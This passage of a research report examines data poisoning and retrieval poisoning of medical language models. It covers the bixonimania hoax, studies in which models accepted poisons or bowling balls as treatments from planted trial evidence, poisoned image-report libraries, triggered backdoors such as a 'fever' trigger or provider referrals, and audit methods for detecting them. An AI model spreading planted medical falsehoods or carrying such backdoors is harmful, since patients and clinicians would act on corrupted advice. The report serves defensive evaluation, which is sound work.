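| Han and colleagues | The weights, and a victim who uses the altered copy | About 1.1% of weights | Probability of false statements and their spread to related text | Low: short statements, models under 10 billion parameters |
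| Das and colleagues | Fine-tuning data, or the weights | Examples containing a chosen term, or edited weights | Inserted terms and text quality | Low: real notes, but an outdated model |
| Lyu and colleagues | The whole training process | Part of 14,068 training records | Wrong mortality predictions after a trigger | Low: real notes, but a model that writes no advice |
| Shi and colleagues | None, since no one attacks | 50,000 unscreened exchanges | Safety of answers, scored by an AI judge | Moderate: real patients' questions, but small models |
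| Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuning data | 10 examples added to 1,000 | A chosen word in creative writing | None |
| Souly and colleagues (fine-tuning) | Fine-tuning data | A roughly fixed number of examples | Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | None |

None of these experiments took place in a working hospital system. Abtahi and colleagues describe eight possible attacks on health care, from a biased radiology model to a compromised vendor, and state that these are projections, not documented incidents. They express medium confidence in five and low confidence in three. Unsafe advice in a public training set is the only problem in the table that researchers found rather than created, and a developer can bring it into a product just by downloading the data.

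## False medical documents on the web and in retrieved sources

A false document can affect a model's answers without entering its training data. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, and clinical tools often retrieve passages from a document library, so a page posted last week can end up in the prompt. The best-known case is bixonimania, an eye condition that a Swedish researcher invented and several chatbots then described as real.

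### The bixonimania case

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the web reaches a language model. Her team made up a condition in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. They gave it a name ending in "-mania", a psychiatric term that should make a doctor suspicious when it is used for an eye condition.

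The first blog post about the condition appeared on March 16, 2024, and the team posted two preprints (papers without peer review) on April 26 and May 6. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that Microsoft's Copilot called it a "rare condition" on April 13, before the first preprint. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that, also in April, Google's Gemini blamed the condition on too much blue light and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it.

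The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a randomised trial in which blue light increased eyelid pigmentation by 15%. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the methods section mentions "fifty made-up individuals", and the listed funder is the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation". Subtler errors include skin types Q and Z, although the standard scale runs from I to VI, and "blue" light with wavelengths of 500–700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red.

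Yet the abstract of *Bixonimania* contains only the subtler errors. It refers to "fifty participants" and gives p-values, as the abstract of a real trial might. A search tool that passed only the abstract to a model would omit the paper's plainest warnings.

Human researchers also missed them. In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. The article cited the hoax and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. *Cureus* retracted it on March 30, 2026. *Nature* reported on the hoax on April 7, and three days later the preprint server withdrew the second preprint for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

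In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses. Her account is more modest than some coverage, which implies that anyone with sore eyes might have received the diagnosis. The published examples are individual answers, with no count of how many attempts produced them, so they don't give an error rate.

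The latest reported answers date from March 2026, before the *Nature* report. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026), ChatGPT first described bixonimania as probably "made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific", but days later called it a "proposed new subtype of periorbital melanosis". Copilot said it was not a widely recognised diagnosis, yet cited articles and case reports as evidence for it. ChatGPT's second answer may have come from the *Cureus* article, which uses the term "periorbital melanosis", whereas the second preprint uses "periorbital hyperpigmentation".

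The hoax now has its own Wikipedia page, so a model that answers correctly today could be repeating the correction. A fair test of whether models can recognise a fake paper would need a new invented disease.

### Whether the falsehood came from training or search

Many people have taken the case as an example of poisoned training data. Osmanovic Thunström emphasises Common Crawl, although she also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet. *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, attributes the answers to training data and response generation. The entry does not represent the OECD's official view.

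The timing suggests that Copilot, at least, drew its answer from web search rather than its training data. If Gadget Review has the date right, Copilot gave the answer 28 days after the first blog post and 13 days before the first preprint. Developers normally need months to collect text, train a model and test it. When Virtualization Review (2024) questioned Copilot that May, Copilot gave a knowledge cutoff in 2021 and offered to search the web with Bing. Chatbots are often wrong about their own cutoffs, but Bing search was a central feature of Copilot.

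The hoax was also very small, consisting of two blog posts and two preprints. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, even 100 planted documents were not enough to teach a model a triggered behaviour. Learning a new word is a different task, but four documents are still very few. They were plenty for a search engine, because no accurate page about bixonimania competed with them.

In some of the tests, the user asked about bixonimania by name. Models often elaborate on an invented term in the prompt, so these answers may not have depended on the hoax documents. ChatGPT also produced the name itself when asked about discoloured eyelids. This is better evidence that the documents influenced its answers, because the model could hardly have invented the same word by chance.

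By March 2026, either route was possible, because newer models could have trained on the preprints and the *Cureus* article. The most direct way to tell the routes apart is to switch search off and ask what bixonimania is. Only details that can't be guessed from the name, such as pink eyelids and blue light, should count as evidence of training. Asking about a second invented disease that has never appeared online also helps. If the model describes that one just as confidently, it is inventing details from the prompt.

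Models with earlier cutoffs provide another check, since one trained before March 2024 cannot have learned the word:

| Model's cutoff | Search | Likely source if the model gives the hoax's details |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | On | Search |
| Before March 2024 | Off | Neither: the stated cutoff is wrong or search is still running |
| After the hoax | Off | Training |
| After the hoax | On | Either |

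The sources a chatbot cites are useful but less conclusive evidence. A link to a fake preprint suggests that search found it, but the model may not have relied on it, and a missing link does not rule out search. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don’t They?* describes chatbots as inconsistent about when they search. The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search* summarises a comparison on more than 4,600 queries, in which AI search systems often cited lesser-known websites than Google did.

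A hospital can run a stronger version of this check on its own library by removing the suspect document and asking the question again. These tests probably cannot be repeated on the chatbots of April 2024, because their vendors have since replaced the models and the search systems around them.

### Following a source or rejecting a dangerous one

Once a false document is in the prompt, the outcome depends on whether the model questions it. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested this with 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, each accompanied by the relevant clinical trials. A typical question asks whether, given these studies, an outcome is higher, lower or the same with a treatment than with a comparator. The researchers replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trials with one of four things:

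- a nonsense word, such as "blirbex"
- a real but usually unsuitable treatment, such as insulin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

This produced 809 altered questions. Nine models, all since superseded, could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". The researchers measured how often each model chose "uncertain" and how often its answer matched the correct answer to the original question, which they call the evidence adherence rate. A high evidence adherence rate is desirable when the question is about a real drug, but worrying when it is about mustard gas.

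Without the trials in the prompt, the models often answered "uncertain" about the altered treatments, but adding the trials made them answer much as they had for the real treatments. Telling a model to act as an experienced clinician made no difference. Telling it to be sceptical helped a little, but on average each model still chose "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

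The models' written reasoning sometimes rationalized the absurdity. One model treated a SIM card as a flat, possibly absorbable material. When the trials were present, up to 80% of responses about poisons showed no sign that the model had detected a problem. Another language model labelled the responses, and its labels matched human judgements in 90% of 70 sampled cases.

The question asked what the studies showed, and "higher" can be a correct reading of an altered study, so a model that gave this answer would not necessarily advise a patient to take heroin. Accepting a nonsense word is also reasonable, because every new drug has an unfamiliar name. A poison can be a medicine at the right dose, as with warfarin, which was a rat poison before doctors prescribed it. To reduce this ambiguity, the researchers added "toxic dose" to the names of substances with life-threatening overdoses. The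 most worrying finding is that the models rarely added a warning, even when they could answer in their own words.

The conflict is hard to remove, because retrieval can correct outdated advice only if the model follows the document over what it learned in training. A model that relied more on its training would reject more false trials, but also more new guidelines. Mo and colleagues leave open how much a model should rely on each. One partial solution is for the model to report what a study found and state separately that the treatment is dangerous, but prompts alone may not achieve this. When the team had another model flag implausible evidence in advance, the two models they tested identified more problems but still tended to follow the evidence.

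### A poisoned library of images and reports

In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how false reports affect tools that take a medical image, retrieve a similar image and its report from a library, and use both to answer a question. They poisoned fewer than 1% of the library's entries with plausible but misleading reports, and tested five models on chest X-rays and tissue samples.

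They used separate measures for the two stages. The retrieval success rate is the share of queries for which a poisoned entry appears among the top results. For the final output, they measured accuracy on questions and image classification, and had several AI judges score written reports for factual consistency and completeness. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100%:

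rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

These are GPT-5's results on yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, averaged over two retrieval systems where the paper gives both:

| Set-up | Rescaled score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 61.3% | 80.7% |
| Clean library | 73.2% | 86.6% |
| Poisoned library, all questions | 65.1% | 82.5% |
| Poisoned library, only questions that retrieved a poisoned entry | 50.0% | 75.0% |

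Poisoning cancelled about two thirds of the benefit of retrieval, but GPT-5 still did slightly better with the poisoned library than with no library. When it received a poisoned entry, it did worse than with no retrieval, although those questions may also have been harder. If GPT-5 scored as well on the other questions as it did with the clean library, it received a poisoned entry for about a third of all questions, far more than the share of library entries that were poisoned. For written reports on the same X-rays, factual consistency fell from 45.2% to 37.1% and completeness from 45.3% to 36.1%.

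The paper reports an average loss of 8.78% across all models and tasks, apparently meaning percentage points, judging by GPT-5's figures. The average combines accuracy with AI judges' scores, so it is not a rate of wrong diagnoses. The experiments covered only two-dimensional images, and the attacker had to add entries to the library and know something about its contents. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to text-based clinical tools.

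The paper reports that models often corrected or refused blatant medical errors, whereas Mo and colleagues found that models accepted bowling balls as treatments. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a model with a patient's X-ray can check the retrieved report against it, but a model asked what a set of trials found has nothing to check the trials against.

### Retrieval compared with training data as a risk

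For tools already in use, retrieved documents are arguably a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. A false page can affect answers as soon as a search engine indexes it. Ahmed and colleagues found that one outdated document per question could overturn most of GPT-5.5's correct answers, whereas Alber and colleagues' pretraining attack required well over a thousand articles, even in a small model.

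Ordinary search failures are also common. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test of six models on daily news questions, in which wrong answers usually came from unhelpful articles. The test was not medical, and an unhelpful article is not necessarily false, but the result suggests that retrieval is a weak point even without an attack.

A tool's exposure to false documents depends on what it can search. A chatbot that searches the open web can find a blog post by anyone, while a hospital tool limited to approved guidelines cannot. A tool restricted to peer-reviewed journals falls in between, since it could have retrieved the *Cureus* article during the 16 months it remained unretracted. Patil and colleagues point out that much medical use of language models is by patients consulting consumer tools directly, whose sources hospitals do not control.

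As with training data, the risk is smaller for well-covered subjects such as warfarin, because a false page would have to outrank many accurate ones in the search results.

For most deployed tools, retrieved falsehoods are a more immediate risk than poisoned training data, but they are easier to trace and remove. A hospital can log the documents behind each answer, delete a false one and rerun the question the same day. Correcting a poisoned model may require further training, and the hospital may never find out which document caused the error.

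The two risks are also connected, since a page that search finds today can enter the next model's training data. If the model had found the planted articles about trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole through search, a link under its answer might have led the warfarin patient's doctor to them, and she could have judged the source herself. If the model had learned the same claim in pretraining, she would have had no link to check.

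## How a model is tested for poisoning

Training on a false claim changes a model's weights but leaves no document for a hospital to find. Researchers who study this kind of poisoning plant the false material themselves, so they know what to look for. A hospital that buys a model doesn't know whether anyone planted false material in its training data, or on what subject.

### What researchers measure

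Researchers rely on three measures, all of which need information that a hospital lacks:

| Measure | Calculation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of targeted prompts that produce the attacker's chosen output | The planted claim or behaviour, and its trigger if it has one |
| Excess harm | Rate of harmful output minus the rate from a matched control | A matched control |
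| Performance on unrelated tasks | Score on tasks the attack did not target, compared with the control's | The attack's target and a matched control |

The attack success rate alone can mislead, because an unpoisoned model may often produce the same output. In Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the poisoned GPT-4o recommended an X-ray for 98.0% of patients, but the model trained on ordinary answers did so for 71.5%, so the attack added 26.5 percentage points. The poisoned model recommended the dangerous drug pair less often, for 60.2% of patients, but the comparison rate was only 0.5%, so the attack caused nearly all of those recommendations. An attack like this is hard to notice if performance on unrelated tasks barely changes.

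A hospital must know which questions to ask a model to calculate an attack success rate. If a planted falsehood concerns one of the 2,000 drugs the hospital uses, a test of 100 drugs chosen at random has a 5% chance of including that drug. Choosing rarely discussed drugs, which are the most likely targets, would probably raise that chance.

Vendors also do not normally supply a matched control. Another company's model is a poor substitute because it differs in many other ways and may have been trained on the same false pages. Without a control, the hospital also cannot interpret a benchmark score. The main exception is a hospital that fine-tunes its own model and suspects one batch of data. It can correct that batch, train a second copy and compare the two.

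### Direct questions and later decisions

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, a non-clinical study from October 2026, Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a model's answer to a direct question predicts the decisions based on its answers. They trained one copy of a model on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and a matched control on the true versions. For two small models, they also trained a third copy on the true statements with a different random seed. Comparing the two copies trained on true statements showed how much results vary without any false statements.

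The direct probe gave the model the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals. The decision test was a game with eight cities on a board. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions from memory, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the city that best fitted the answers. These are the results for four of the eight models:

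| Model | False capital preferred in direct probe | False capital picked in game, true → false training | Game accuracy, true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Across all eight models, the falsely trained copies preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct probes. In the game, false training raised the share of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

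Part of this gap comes from the game's design, because one wrong answer is not enough to change the pick. But the gap also appeared on single questions. The smallest model favoured the false capital in every direct probe, but when a question separated the two capitals, its answer favoured the false one on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the truthful copies. The direct probes also resembled the training statements, which probably raised their rates.

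Training on false claims caused other errors too. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false answer only 10.3 points more often. Some answers fitted the true capital and others the false one, and together they could point to a third city. A poisoned clinical model might likewise make a mistake that looks unrelated to the planted claim.

Poisoning sometimes changed a model's decisions even on facts it still got right in the direct probe. With half as many false statements, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of 18 for the next smallest. Between two truthful copies, such switches occurred on an average of only 3 boards for the smallest model and 1.5 for the next smallest.

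The pass-or-fail result hid a large change in the probabilities. For the facts that the smallest model passed, the true capital was about 100 million times as probable as the false one, averaged per token, before training on false information, and only about 1.2 times as probable afterward. A tester with access to the probabilities could see that change, but a doctor using a chat window could not.

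Correcting a model's facts did not always correct its decisions. In one experiment, false statements replaced all the true ones about the chosen countries in the original training data. After further training on the true capitals, the model preferred them in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but its game accuracy was 10.8%, slightly below chance. A truthful model given the same extra training scored 88.4%. When the original training data kept the true statements alongside the false ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. This mixed case is closer to medicine, where a planted claim usually appears alongside accurate text.

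In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on Facebook posts claiming that Australian police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced various kinds of legal action, and police had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. A claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of the model's 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 included the number 183, so searching for it would have missed the other eight.

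These results suggest that a clinical test should include both direct questions and patient cases. A tester could ask whether trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is safe with warfarin, then describe a patient on warfarin who has a bladder infection and ask what to prescribe. The direct question may reveal a planted claim more reliably, while the case better shows the harm that claim could cause. Testers should also judge the meaning of each answer rather than search for particular words.

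The study cannot show how often a poisoned clinical model would harm a patient. It involved no medical decisions, and a doctor doesn't choose a treatment by applying a fixed rule to seven answers. The doses were also very high, with false statements making up 21% to 35% of the training tokens in the detailed tests of the two smallest models. For Qwen3.5-9B, false picks rose by 2.4 points, but the results varied so much between training runs that chance could explain the increase.

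### Screening answers against a knowledge graph

A hospital that doesn't know what to ask could instead check everything the model writes. Besides poisoning their own models, Alber and colleagues built a screen for this, which the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes:

1. GPT-4 extracts medical relations from the text, each with two concepts and a link between them, such as "aspirin – may treat – headache".
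2. The software matches each relation to the closest concepts and link in BIOS, a knowledge graph of 416,302 relations compiled automatically from PubMed papers and abstracts.
3. If the graph doesn't contain the matched relation, the software flags it as possible misinformation.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with a precision of 80.3% and an F1 of 85.7%. Together with its reported accuracy of 78.1%, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen's specificity was only about 44%. Flagging every passage in such a test set would give an F1 of about 83%.

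The researchers also tried UMLS, a large medical vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, as the graph. It has so few suitable relations that no path leads from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. With UMLS, the screen recognised only about 11% of true relations, but its F1 was still 81.8%, close to the score it would get by flagging everything.

Harmful passages should be much rarer in a working clinic. If 100 of 10,000 passages are harmful, the screen catches about 92 of them, and its precision depends on its specificity:

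| Specificity | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 44%, as the test results imply | about 5,540 | 1.6% |
| 90% | 990 | 8.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 48% |

Some false alarms would come from true findings too new to be in the graph, so the screen could flag a model for giving up-to-date advice. Updating the graph regularly would reduce these.

The screen could also miss the error in the hypothetical warfarin patient's case. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole treats bladder infections, and the screen checks only relations that the text states, so it would not detect a missing warning.

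A false reassurance can also pass. The software checks a negative statement by looking up the positive version and reversing the result. "Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" correctly passes because the graph has no relation saying that aspirin treats it. But the false statement "trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole does not interact with warfarin" would also pass if the graph lacked that interaction.

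Even a correct flag does not show that somebody planted the statement, because hallucination and outdated knowledge can trigger the same flag.

### Auditing training data and fine-tuned models

A developer who has the fine-tuning data can search it for triggers. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a temporary model on part of the data, then removes one word at a time from the examples and measures how much the model's score for a chosen output falls. The method flags words with an unusually strong average effect as suspected triggers and deletes the examples that pair them with the chosen output. The developer then trains the final model on the remaining data.

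The researchers tested SCOUT on two medical attacks whose triggers look normal in clinical text. In one, the word "fever" pushed a diagnostic model towards conditions related to hypertension. In the other, words about eyesight made a chatbot recommend a particular provider and include a booking link.

| Attack | Model | Attack success without SCOUT | With SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | DistilBERT | 94.2% | 31.4% |
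| Fever | MobileBERT | 95.8% | 24.6% |
| Referral | DialoGPT-small | 100% | 22.9% |
| Referral | Pythia-1B | 90.3% | 52.3% |

SCOUT reduced these attacks substantially but seldom eliminated them. The largest models tested had only about a billion parameters. The user must specify which output the attacker wants or repeat the search for every possible output. Repeating the search is feasible for a model that chooses among 22 diagnoses, but much harder for one that writes free text.

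SCOUT is better at cleaning data than at showing that somebody poisoned it. It flags words whose influence is above a chosen percentile, so it will flag some words even in a clean dataset. Some of these words may name symptoms that the model needs to learn from.

Other methods do not need the training data. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. Like the poem attack described earlier, theirs tied the planted content to a whole task instead of a trigger. The audit has two stages:

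1. The software gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and compares their probabilities for the next token. It shortlists the three tasks with the largest differences.
2. It collects 90 answers per shortlisted task from each model. It then looks for new wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the base model's.

The audit named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models. Only 53 of the attacks had put the planted content into at least 60% of answers, and the audit did better on those, naming the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, apparently because ordinary fine-tuning had led that model to use the phrase "make sure" often.

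A hospital could consider this approach when it downloads a fine-tuned model whose original is also available, but the target task has to be on the list. When the researchers removed it, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. More varied training data also made the target harder to find. With 20 harmless tasks in the training data, the audit identified the right task for 8 of 12 models, but with 40 or 100 it identified at most two. A longer shortlist brought the number back to eight, but generating the answers took about three times the resources.

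None of the attacks in the main test was medical. The second stage looks for repeated wording, so it could miss a false claim about a drug if the model phrases it differently each time. It could also flag a harmless disclaimer that a medical model has learned to add to every answer.

Hidden triggers are hard to find even with full access to the weights. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 models with planted behaviours and found that no method reliably exposed every one without the training data or a clean model for comparison.

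### Provenance records and questions for vendors

A provenance record lists where each piece of training data came from, when it entered the dataset and who changed it. If a developer finds a planted answer, they can use the record to find everything else from the same contractor or website. These records are most practical for small fine-tuning sets.

Data with clear provenance can still be false. The *Cureus* article that cited bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. A staff member who added false notes during normal work would also leave an ordinary-looking record, although investigators could later use it to trace the notes.

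The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) recommends that US healthcare organisations ask vendors how they trace data from its source to the model's output and what controls they have against poisoning. It also suggests asking for an AI bill of materials, which lists a product's models, training data and outside components. This could show that a product uses a model fine-tuned by a third party. The guide advises hospitals to consider poisoning before deployment and to require notice when a vendor changes the training data.

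The guide is voluntary and describes vendors' data governance and model integrity as "difficult to verify". A vendor's description of its controls is weaker evidence than a test result, so a hospital could ask which planted behaviours the vendor tried to detect, how many it found and how many clean models it wrongly flagged. None of the experiments described above tested a product in clinical use, and it is unclear whether any hospital or vendor routinely runs such tests.

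Farhad Abtahi, who led the study of possible attacks on health care, warns that the effects of poisoning may become visible only months or years later, according to Karolinska Institutet (2026). By then, a vendor may have retired the model. A hospital that runs its own model can keep the old model file and fine-tuning data, so investigators can reproduce the suspect answers and train a corrected copy for comparison.
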